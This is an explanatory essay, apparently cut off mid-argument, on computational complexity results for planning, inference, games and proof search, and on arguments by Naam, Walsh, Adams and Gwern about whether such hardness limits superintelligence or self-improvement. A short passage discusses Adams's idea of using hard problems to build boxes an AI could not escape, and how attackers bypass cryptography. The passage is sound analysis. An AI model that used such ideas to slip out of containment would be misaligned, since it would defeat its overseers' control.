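# Whether planning and similar cognitive tasks scale super-polynomially, and what that implies for superintelligence

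## The question and the terms it needs

Planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The computation required tends to grow steeply with the planning horizon, the number of steps that a plan looks ahead. A planner with two options at each step faces 1,024 possible sequences over ten steps and 1,048,576 over twenty, so doubling the horizon means roughly a thousand times the work. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, noise also makes many kinds of prediction require exponentially more measurements as they extend further into the future.

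Computer scientists have found steep growth of this kind in formal versions of planning, inference and game play. Some writers infer that it limits how capable a superintelligence could be, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. If planning twice as far ahead takes a thousand times as much computation, for example, even a superintelligence might not be able to plan much better than a human.

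The thousandfold increase alone doesn't show whether the work grows exponentially or polynomially. For the planner with two options per step, the next doubling, from 20 steps to 40, multiplies the work by about a million. If every doubling instead multiplied the work by a thousand, the work would grow as roughly the tenth power of the number of steps, which is steep but polynomial. With a trillion times its resources, the ten-step planner would reach about 50 steps under the exponential growth and about 160 under the polynomial growth.

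### Growth rates

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time and memory, depend on the size of the instance. An instance is one particular case of the problem, such as planning a delivery round for a given list of cities. Its size, n, is the length of its description, measured for example by the number of cities, variables or digits.

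Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n bounds it. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n squared steps, so doubling their length quadruples the work. Growth is exponential, in the simplest case, if each added unit of size multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. For example, adding a ten-digit dial to a lock multiplies the number of combinations to try by ten. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson likens the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

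Super-polynomial growth eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Exponential growth is the best-known case, but some super-polynomial rates are much slower. One is n to the power log2 n, where the exponent rises from 4 at n = 16 to 10 at n = 1,024. Factoring is a practical example. The fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number takes very roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which is far fewer than trying every divisor but still grows faster than any polynomial. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on nobody finding a much faster method.

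Theorists equate "efficient" with "polynomial", and Aaronson (2017) explains why in *P ?= NP*. A polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time, and switching from one ordinary digital computer to another changes the number of steps by at most a polynomial factor. But the growth rate alone doesn't determine the running time at any particular input size. An algorithm that took 1.0000001^n steps would need about one step at n = 1,000,000, whereas one that took n^1000 steps would need more than 10^300 at n = 2. Aaronson answers that such cases rarely arise, and that most of the polynomial-time problems people care about have linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms, though this is an observation about known algorithms.

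### Complexity classes

Complexity classes sort yes-or-no problems by the resources that solving them takes. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, such as whether a road map has a route between two towns shorter than 100 kilometres. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, on grids of any size, is the usual example: finding a solution may take hours, while checking a completed grid takes moments. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P also belongs to NP.)

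PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long the computation runs. One is whether the first player can force a win at noughts and crosses on a large board. The answer depends on every reply to every move, but a program can follow one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time. A familiar example is whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board.

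Each of the four classes lies inside the next. P is inside NP because a program that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a proof. NP is inside PSPACE because a program can test every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE is inside EXPTIME because a computer with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many distinct states, so it must either halt within exponential time or return to an earlier state and loop forever.

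Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match reduces to satisfying a set of logical clauses. Each country gets three true-or-false variables ("France is red", "France is green", "France is blue"), and the clauses require that every country has at least one colour and that no two neighbours share one. An assignment that satisfies all the clauses gives a colouring, and if no such assignment exists, the map cannot be coloured this way. A fast method for satisfying clauses would therefore also colour maps fast.

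The reduction runs from map colouring to clause satisfaction, so it shows that clause satisfaction is at least as hard as map colouring, up to polynomial factors. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying clauses that each contain at most three variables or their negations, is NP-complete. Theorists soon found hundreds more NP-complete problems of practical importance, including the travelling salesperson problem of finding a round trip through a set of cities within a given length. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

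"Hard" in this sense describes how difficult a problem is for a general method that must solve every instance, including the worst of each size. A particular instance may still be easy. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes this point to his students in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Software now often solves or closely approximates practical instances of NP-complete problems, and Fortnow treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, whereas an older generation took it as a reason to give up.

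### Which separations have a proof

One complexity class can be contained in another and still be equal to it. The important proven separation is between P and EXPTIME. It follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. The proof uses a program D that takes the text of any program as input, runs that program on its own text for an exponential number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. D needs only exponential time. If some polynomial-time program M always agreed with D, adding enough blank lines to M's text would make the exponential step limit exceed M's running time. Given this padded text, D would run M to completion and reverse its answer, so the two would disagree, which contradicts the assumption.

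So EXPTIME-complete problems, such as n-by-n chess, provably need super-polynomial time in the worst case. The theorem also implies that at least one of the three steps from P up to EXPTIME leads to a strictly larger class, but nobody has proved which.

Most theorists believe that P differs from NP. If so, P also differs from PSPACE, which contains NP. Neither separation has an accepted proof, so the claim that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems take super-polynomial time remains a well-supported conjecture. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), Fortnow explained why a proof is difficult. Program D's trick of running another program and contradicting it provably cannot settle P against NP on its own. A polynomial-time algorithm also need not search for anything. Fortnow gave the example of finding cliques, groups of k people in a network who all know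 one another. An algorithm might compute a list of numbers from the network's table of links and announce a clique whenever two entries at prime-numbered positions are far enough apart. A proof that P differs from NP must rule out this nonsensical method and infinitely many others. Fortnow saw no viable approach, and wrote that theorists cannot even prove that satisfiability lacks a quadratic algorithm.

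AI systems have since produced results close to this question. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs in November 2026 about VP versus VNP, a mathematical analogue of P versus NP. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1979, and it concerns which polynomials small arithmetic circuits can compute. Both companies claim that the two classes differ, and both wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. РБК-Украина's *Прорыв после 47 лет поисков* adds that Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked its work. Neither result would settle P versus NP.

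A second claim, if it survives review, would point the other way. In *Another AI Breakthrough*, Twyman passes on a summary by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of an AI-generated algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm's running time reportedly grows far more slowly than the exponential rate theorists had assumed to be the minimum, though still very fast. The account is second-hand, and the algorithm would not show that P equals NP. But it illustrates why "exponential" and "super-polynomial" should be kept distinct, since a problem that doesn't need exponential time could still need super-polynomial time.

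The definitions of these classes don't specify who or what does the computing. A proof that P differs from NP would establish a limit on all classical digital computation and, as Aaronson points out, plausibly on human brains too. How far one solver can get ahead of another under the same limit is a separate question, and answering it requires reading the growth rates in the right direction.

### Cost curves and ability curves

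"Planning scales super-polynomially" can mean that the computation needed for planning grows super-polynomially with the size of the task, which suggests a limit on planning ability. It can also mean that planning ability grows super-polynomially with the resources available, which suggests very rapid growth in that ability.

A cost curve gives the resources needed for a task as a function of its size, n. An ability curve gives the largest task a solver can manage as a function of its resources. The two curves are inverses, the same graph with the axes swapped, so a steep cost curve means a flat ability curve. If the resources needed eventually exceed every fixed power of n, then the solvable size eventually falls below every fixed root of the resources, such as the square root or cube root.

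Some tasks scale in the opposite way. To find a name in an alphabetical list, a computer can look at the middle entry, discard the wrong half and repeat. Ten looks are enough for about a thousand names and twenty for about a million. The number of looks needed grows as the logarithm of the list's length, so the length a computer can search grows exponentially with the number of looks. If planning scaled this way, a small advantage in computing would let a system solve enormously larger planning problems.

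A thousandfold increase in resources makes the difference concrete. Take the factor as 1,024, which is 2 to the 10, and start every solver at a size of 1,024:

| Cost of an instance of size n | Solvable size after the increase | Change |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,048,576 | 1,024 times larger |
| n cubed | about 10,300 | about ten times larger |
| n to the power log2 n | about 1,436 | about 40 percent larger |
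| 2 to the n | 1,034 | 10 units larger |

In the third row, the cost is 2 raised to the square of log2 n, because n equals 2 to the power log2 n. At n = 1,024 that is 2 to the 100, and the increase raises the budget to 2 to the 110. The new size is therefore 2 to the power of the square root of 110, or about 1,436. The last two rows both describe super-polynomial costs, but the solvable problem size grows by 40 percent in one and 1 percent in the other.

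The benefit of more compute also depends on the starting point. If the compute needed to plan n steps ahead grows as 2^n, a thousandfold increase adds about ten steps, whatever the planner's current horizon. Ten more steps double the horizon of a planner that looks ten steps ahead, but add only about 1% to the horizon of one that looks 1,024 steps ahead.

How fast ability appears to grow also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose that the computation needed to plan n steps ahead grows as 2 to the n. The number of steps a planner can look ahead then rises only with the logarithm of its computation, while the number of sequences it can examine rises in direct proportion. A logarithmic scale can also make fast growth look slow. If the computation needed grows as n cubed, every thousandfold increase multiplies the solvable problem size by ten, but the logarithm of that size rises by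 a fixed amount, as the number of steps does in the exponential case. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic in this way, and a lead of 400 points means an expected score ten times the opponent's.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, runs into this problem with his unit of intelligence. In one of his models, a mind of intelligence 2 is four times as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1, and each further unit is harder to add than the last. If we square his unit, the two minds score 4 and 1, and difficulty becomes proportional to the score. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also reframes the relation: instead of measuring the shrinking gain in intelligence from each fixed addition of computation, we can measure how much more computation each doubling of intelligence requires. Progress then slows only if the supply of computation fails to keep up. Complexity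 theory describes how the computation needed for a precisely defined problem grows, but it doesn't provide a unit for judging whether ten more steps of foresight are a little or a lot.

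## What has been proved about the difficulty of planning

A theorem about planning needs an exact definition of a planning problem. The usual one goes back to STRIPS, a planning system that the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1971, and theorists call its simplest form propositional planning. An instance consists of:

- state variables, each of which is true or false at any moment;
- actions, each with preconditions (values that certain variables must have beforehand) and effects (values that the action gives to certain variables);
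- a start, which fixes the value of every variable;
- a goal, which fixes the values of some of them.

A plan must lead from the start to a state that satisfies the goal.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives an example with three blocks. Block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The goal is to put A on B and B on C by moving one block at a time. Twelve variables describe the situation. Nine record what each block rests on, and three record whether each block's top is clear. There are 18 actions, one of which moves C from A to the table. Its preconditions are that C is clear and on A. Its effects are that C is on the table and no longer on A, and that A is clear.

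The shortest plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Planning researchers call this instance the Sussman anomaly, because a planner that pursues the two goals one after the other has to undo the first to reach the second. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, A is under both other blocks, and it has to take B off again to free A.

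### What blind search costs

A planner with no information about blocks can only try sequences of actions. With b options at each step (the branching factor) and a plan of d steps, there are b to the power d sequences. With ten options, each further step multiplies the work by ten, so a millionfold increase in computing lets the planner search plans six steps longer in the same time. A computer that tests a billion sequences per second can test every nine-step sequence in one second, but would need about 3,200 years to test every 20-step sequence. A computer a million times faster would need a little over a day.

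This calculation shows what one crude method costs, and a better method may avoid most of the work. Many sequences lead to the same state, for instance. Three blocks can form only 13 different arrangements, so a planner that remembers which arrangements it has already reached never has to examine more than 13. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel makes a similar point about games. Chess supposedly owes its difficulty to its enormous number of possible moves, but he shows that nim, in which players take turns removing counters from heaps, has more moves than chess at moderate sizes and still has a very easy winning strategy. (Write the heap sizes in binary, and always leave an even number of ones in every column.)

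Remembering states helps only while there are few of them. Describing ten blocks takes 110 variables, and the blocks can form about 59 million arrangements. In general, n variables allow up to 2^n states.

### When every outcome is certain

Bylander proved that deciding whether a propositional planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. One half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with n variables it has fewer than 2^n steps. That may be too long to store, so instead of writing the plan down, the algorithm tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks whether the goal can be reached through it, with half the steps on each side. It splits each half again in the same way, reusing its memory. After n splits only single actions remain, so the algorithm never holds more than about n states in memory at once,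 although it may run for an extremely long time.

The other half shows that planning is at least as hard as any other problem in PSPACE. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Bylander turns any Turing machine with a polynomial amount of tape into a planning problem. The variables record the symbol in each cell, the machine's position on the tape and its internal state, and the actions carry out the machine's steps. The goal is for the machine to accept its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. A fast general planner could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

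So deciding whether a plan exists takes super-polynomial time if, as theorists expect, P differs from PSPACE. Writing out the plan can take exponential time regardless. Suppose that the variables are the digits of a binary counter, and that each digit has one action, which turns it from 0 to 1 if all the lower digits are 1 and resets those to 0. Getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2^n − 1 actions, which is more than a billion with 30 variables. (A two-line program could describe this particular plan, so a long plan need not be a complicated one.)

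Planning can remain hard even when every action is simple. Bylander found that only severe restrictions make planning tractable, meaning solvable in polynomial time. Limiting every action to two preconditions and two effects leaves the problem PSPACE-complete. The problem becomes easier, though still NP-complete, if actions can make variables true but never false. A shortest plan then needs at most one action per variable, so it can be checked quickly, but finding a plan is still hard because early choices can rule out later ones. Bylander shows this by encoding 3-SAT, with some actions committing a logical variable to being true or false and others marking the clauses that this choice satisfies.

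Planning takes polynomial time if each action changes only one variable and preconditions only require variables to be true. The planner can then make every useful variable true before making false the ones the goal requires to be false. In a slightly modified blocks world, which fits this description, the planner can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, using at most two moves per block. However, finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard. Finding the shortest plan can be NP-complete even when actions have no preconditions. For example, if each action makes three variables true, the problem is like hiring the fewest people to cover a list of skills when each person has three.

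The results hold for any planner because they concern the problem rather than the method. Bylander considered them discouraging for general-purpose planning and expected the field to shift to studying many special-purpose problems, each with its own algorithm.

### Chance and hidden information

Propositional planning assumes that actions always work and that the planner knows the state of the world. A Markov decision process drops the first assumption. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state and the reward for getting there. The planner sees the current state at every step and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected total reward.

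Even when outcomes are uncertain, a planner with a fixed number of steps can work backward from the end. With one step left, it can work out the best action in each state directly. With two steps left, it can use those results to value each action, and so on back to the present. The work is polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is also P-complete, so spreading the work over many processors most likely can't speed it up dramatically, although it can when the outcomes are certain.

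But an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the number of states is impractical if there are too many states to list. Littman et al. (1995) argued in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that large problems still lacked practical algorithms, even though they could be solved efficiently in theory. A factory with 30 machines, each either working or broken, has over a billion states. If we describe the factory by its 30 variables instead of listing every state, the same algorithm takes time exponential in the length of the description.

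No algorithm can solve every case of this version in polynomial time. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, reports that Michael Littman proved it EXPTIME-complete in 1997, and outlines a new proof. If a plan must reach its goal whatever happens, planning is like playing against an opponent, because the planner chooses some steps and chance determines the others. A polynomial-memory computation that alternates in this way can do everything an ordinary computer can do in exponential time. Since P provably differs from EXPTIME, this hardness result doesn't depend on any conjecture.

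The second assumption fails whenever a planner sees only part of the situation, as when a doctor observes symptoms but not the disease. The best action may then depend on everything observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are over a billion histories after 30 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete under partial observation, even if the description lists every state. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can follow one history at a time.

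The problem is so hard because it can encode a game in which chance and the planner take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the planner has to make every clause true. Before they start, chance secretly picks one clause, and the process tracks only that clause. The planner doesn't know which one, so it can be sure of success only if it satisfies them all. Because the check is hidden, planning for a process with a short list of states can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

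*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* also shows that if certain complexity classes differ, as they most likely do, even unlimited preparation would not allow a planner to act optimally with polynomial time and memory once the process had started. Considering only policies with short descriptions makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy belongs to a class between NP and PSPACE, although it is still at least as hard as any problem in NP.

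Hidden information adds even more difficulty when variables describe the states. A planner that can't see the state must track the set of states it might be in. Five true-or-false variables give 32 states but over four billion possible sets of them. The table below combines Rintanen's results for states described by variables with the 1987 results for states listed one by one. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2-EXPTIME allows time that is exponential in an exponential.

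| What the planner observes | States listed one by one | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with certain outcomes | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Everything, with uncertain outcomes | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

The two columns differ in the task as well as the description. The middle column is about maximizing expected reward over a limited number of steps, while the right-hand column is about reaching a goal with certainty by a plan of any length. The last three entries on the right provably require super-polynomial time. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) call such problems "provably intractable" and use "probably intractable" for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete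 problems.

Some planning problems have no general algorithm. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether any plan has a probability of success above a given threshold. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, says this holds when the planner has no fixed limit on the number of steps and has only probabilistic information about the state.

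The proof treats a plan as a string of symbols and the world as a very simple machine that reads the string once and moves at random among a fixed number of internal states. *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009) describes how randomness lets such machines carry out any computation. Roughly, the string records a program's run, and the machine uses random choices to check whether each step follows from the one before. Repeating the record lets the evidence build up. A good enough plan exists exactly when the program eventually halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

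Fixing the number of steps makes the problem decidable again. So does requiring certain success, as Rintanen notes, because the planner then only needs to track which states are possible, not their exact probabilities. If later rewards count for less, a planner can compute the best achievable value to any desired accuracy, since rewards far enough in the future add almost nothing. But it can't always determine whether that value exceeds an exact threshold.

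### Teammates and opponents

Dividing information between cooperating agents makes planning harder. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues studied teams whose members see different things and can't freely share what they see, such as football-playing robots. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, they proved that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete with two or more agents, even if there are fewer steps than states. NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP provably differs from P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this planning problem.

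The proof uses a tiling puzzle on a huge board, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The process picks two squares and shows each agent the location of one. Each agent must then name a tile for its square, and the agents avoid a penalty only if their answers fit together. Since neither knows the other's square, the only safe policy is to agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire board. Thirty binary digits are enough to describe a board a billion squares wide. To keep the process small here too, the proof uses a hidden check. The process discards almost all information about the two squares, then requires the agents to repeat their locations while it checks a digit that they can't identify.

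Suppose the two agents' observations together always reveal the exact state. If the agents could share those observations at every step, they would face an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved in polynomial time. So a single system that pools its information may have an easier planning problem than a team that can't, and giving the team more computing power would not change which problem it has to solve.

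Planning against an opponent is hard for similar reasons. In *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (1981), Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the result stated in the title. An algorithm can solve the game in exponential time by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards through every position. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed that no algorithm is much faster in general by constructing positions in which chess moves imitate a game on logical formulas that was already known to be EXPTIME-complete.

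How hard a game is to solve depends heavily on how long it can last. Noughts and crosses ends once the board is full, but chess pieces can move back and forth, so a forced win on a large board may take exponentially many moves. A rule that ended every game after a polynomial number of moves would put generalised chess in PSPACE.

The complexity of Go also depends on its rules. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that Go is PSPACE-hard by turning logical formulas into board positions. According to Wolfe, in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, J. M. Robson later proved it EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, which allow some long cycles of repeated positions. Robson's proof does not work under the "superko" rule, which forbids repeating any earlier position, and the exact complexity of Go under that rule is unknown. Players would rarely notice the difference between the two rules, which suggests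 that a game's complexity class is a poor guide to how hard it is to play well.

### Inference and proof

Planning also requires judging what is true, and similar results apply to that task. A Bayesian network describes how uncertain variables depend on one another, for example how likely each symptom is given each disease. Inference is calculating the probability of one variable after observing others. The network may be small even though n yes-or-no variables have 2^n combinations of values.

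Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A network can represent a logical formula. Each variable is true or false with equal probability, each clause depends on the variables in it, and a final node is true when all the clauses are true. The probability that the final node is true is above zero exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies the formula.

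Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a probability, which would often be good enough, can be NP-hard. Simulation gives good estimates when there are no observations to account for. But if an observation is very rare, almost every simulated case contradicts it and has to be thrown away. Answering "50 percent" is never off by more than 50 percentage points, and unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller error on every network.

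*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu 2026) extends this to decisions. Suppose a drug regulator knows exactly how a trial produces its results and has to choose an action after seeing one. Unless one action is best in every state of the world, no polynomial-time rule always chooses optimally, assuming that two complexity classes differ as theorists expect. Accepting less than the optimal choice doesn't help if the guarantee has to hold after every possible result, because an efficient rule can then guarantee no more than a fixed action chosen without looking at the evidence. Liu finds that simulation does work if there are few enough possible results and the rule may occasionally fail.

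Searching for proofs is hard in the same way as planning. No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. If the proof is limited to n symbols, a computer can try every string up to that length, but this takes about 2^n attempts. According to Aaronson, Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann in a 1956 letter whether a much faster method exists. Gödel thought a method taking only n or n squared steps would let machines replace mathematicians' reasoning on yes-or-no questions. If any polynomial number of steps is allowed, his question becomes whether P equals NP.

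### The tractable cognition thesis

People plan, infer and prove things every day with finite brains. Bylander opened his paper by arguing that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so a theory that requires them can't explain intelligence. He applied the same reasoning to robots. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij developed the idea most fully in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), which holds that human cognitive abilities must consist in computing tractable functions. If a psychologist proposes that people choose the best possible plan, and finding that plan turns out to be intractable, the proposal needs revision, perhaps by limiting the situations to which it applies.

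Van Rooij argues that "tractable" should cover more than polynomial-time problems. Some problems take time that is exponential in only one feature of the instance, such as the number of goals, and polynomial in everything else. People could solve these reliably if that feature stays small in daily life. Theorists call this looser standard fixed-parameter tractability. It also fits planning better, because a problem with thousands of variables may be manageable if it needs only a few steps.

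People surely use heuristics, rules that often give good answers without a guarantee for every instance. A critic could raise this against the thesis, but an accurate theory would then have to describe what the heuristics achieve, which is less than solving the original problem. The thesis still weakens one inference from the theorems. If humans don't solve the general planning problem, we can't infer from its difficulty how close human planning is to the best that is physically possible.

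### From theorems to actual planners

Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so the number of positions is finite and a lookup table could list the best move in each. The table would be impossibly large, but the theorem about n-by-n boards sets no lower bound on the difficulty of the 8-by-8 game. Hardness proofs for arbitrary positions also don't show that the starting position is hard. Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledged that their result has no direct relevance to playing Go from an empty board. Bob Hearn, who had spent a fair amount of time on the complexity of Go under superko, wrote on a mailing list that he didn't think such questions were really relevant to computer Go.

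The hard instances in these proofs are also artificial, since they encode the workings of a computer or a logical formula. How often real problems resemble them has to be measured. A planner may not need the best plan. In the blocks world, for example, it is easy to find a plan with at most two moves per block but hard to find the shortest one. Approximation doesn't always help, though, as the results on Bayesian inference show.

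A problem's complexity class doesn't determine how much better one solver can be than another. Suppose two planners can each examine a trillion sequences of actions. One considers ten options at every step and looks 12 steps ahead. The other has learned to discard all but the two most promising options at each step, so it can look almost 40 steps ahead. The computing each needs grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the first would need about 10^28 times as much as the second to look equally far ahead.

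## Arguments that computational hardness limits superintelligence

Writers have inferred three limits on AI from results like these. Some argue that even the best possible mind would do only slightly better than people at hard tasks. Others argue that a system improving its own intelligence would soon slow down, because each gain would be harder to achieve than the last. And a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claims to have proved that training on human behaviour cannot feasibly produce a human-like AI.

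### Hard tasks and slight gains

People who argue that hardness caps performance rarely spell out every step. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument from posts by Naam and others and fills in the gaps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. If so, the best agent solves instances only slightly larger than other agents can.
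4. Solving slightly larger instances earns only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent makes little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI makes little difference overall.

Gwern accepts the logic but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false.

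Step 1 treats the tasks an agent meets as if they were the general problems in the theorems, which require exact answers to every instance. Practical instances are often easier, and an agent can also replace a hard task with an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can paint lines or barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. A self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

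The argument relies mostly on step 3. If the computation required rises steeply with problem size, a solver gains little by adding resources to a method it already uses. But step 3 compares different solvers, which may use different methods. For example, the planner that discarded all but two options per step looked over three times as far ahead with the same amount of computing.

Gwern also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Well-optimised code on specialised chips can run several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary code, and a technology company with millions of processor cores can use more computing power. More computing power is a good answer to step 3 for polynomial tasks but a poor one for exponential tasks, where an agent needs a better method to get far ahead.

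Chess and Go show that a machine can get far ahead of people at a task that is formally hard. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, has argued that some mathematical problems will always be so hard for computers that people working on them will never run out of work. He also cites chess and Go as the most impressive performances by AI so far. As Gwern notes, this undermines his argument, because both games are hard in the same sense and programs already play them far better than any human. A defender could reply that the hardness theorems concern boards of any size, whereas real boards are fixed, but most tasks people perform are limited in size too.

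In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues more generally that if P differs from NP, people plausibly face the same limit as machines. The gap between them therefore can't be inferred from that limit. The speed of light likewise limits both bicycles and jet aircraft, but nobody could use it to work out which is faster, or by how much. To defeat humanity, Aaronson writes, robots would only need better heuristics than the imperfect ones that people inherited from a billion years of evolution. They would not have to solve every NP problem in polynomial time, and a proof that P equals NP would not guarantee that they could defeat humanity.

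Since the argument doesn't depend on any fact about human ability, it should apply equally well to a less able animal. Gwern imagines a roundworm with 302 neurons arguing that much cleverer creatures are impossible. The worm reasons that finding the best way through a maze is exponentially difficult, so extra neurons would use a lot of energy and bring smaller and smaller benefits. Its reasoning is no worse than the human version, but animals with more neurons do many things that no worm can.

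Steps 4 and 5 concern the value of small gains rather than computation, and in a competition a small advantage may decide who wins. Step 7 also fails, because many small effects can add up to a large one. Producing a world-class human Go player takes a pool of millions of children and at least 15 years of training, whereas copying a trained program takes only another computer. Software no more able than a person could therefore change society through the number of copies alone.

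*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) uses computational hardness against a narrower claim, that machine intelligence will grow exponentially once machines can redesign themselves. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, argues that no improvement in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable, and that even exponential improvement is not enough for algorithms whose computational demands grow faster than exponentially. He still expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves.

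Suppose that computing power doubles every year and that a task takes n factorial steps, where n factorial is the number of ways to put n items in order. Going from 20 items to 21 multiplies the number of steps by 21, which takes about 4.4 years of growth in computing power to offset. Going from 100 to 101 takes about 6.7 years. Progress keeps slowing down, as Walsh says, but it continues as long as computing power keeps doubling.

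Walsh acknowledges that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that AI relies on heuristics. He replies that heuristics have limits too, so there will be problems that a superhuman intelligence can't solve well, even approximately. The results on approximate Bayesian inference support him, if P differs from NP. But they don't show how close anyone is to those limits. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is near them, and little reason to think it is far below them.

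In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams (2026), who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues that any superintelligence would face hard problems, just as people do, however clever it is. He complains that people who worry about superintelligence usually assume it has godlike computing powers and discuss only whether it could act on the physical world. He also argues that "hardness" has a definition from which people can prove theorems, while "intelligence" does not. He concludes that fears of AI destroying humanity are at best too hard to test to justify extreme measures such as banning whole branches of research.

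Adams is right that no mind could be computationally omnipotent. Aaronson notes that trying every possible proof of 1,000 symbols would take a computer until long after the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation. But a system could greatly exceed the best humans without being able to complete such a search. And if the lack of a definition prevents anyone from proving theorems about intelligence, then no one can derive a limit on it from hardness theorems without further assumptions.

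Adams also proposes using hard problems deliberately, as cryptographers do, to build boxes that no intelligence can escape. Hard worst cases aren't enough for cryptography, because almost every key has to be difficult to break. The conjecture behind much of cryptography implies that P differs from NP, and Aaronson notes that it might be an even stronger claim. An attacker may also avoid the hard problem altogether. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the US National Security Agency has got around encryption by intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, stealing keys, tapping cables, and exploiting software flaws that nobody else has found. The difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Adams doesn't claim that methods from cryptography carry over neatly to AI safety.

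### The cost of self-improvement

Naam's argument is about the difficulty of making a better mind, not of performing tasks with one. In two 2014 posts, he compares designing intelligence to computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as in the 1950s. Even the field's fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows as the square of the problem's size.

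Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of effort. A team of intelligence 1 supplies one unit. An AI twice as intelligent supplies two, which is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. That is about 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence, so Naam concludes that the AI could not set off runaway improvement.

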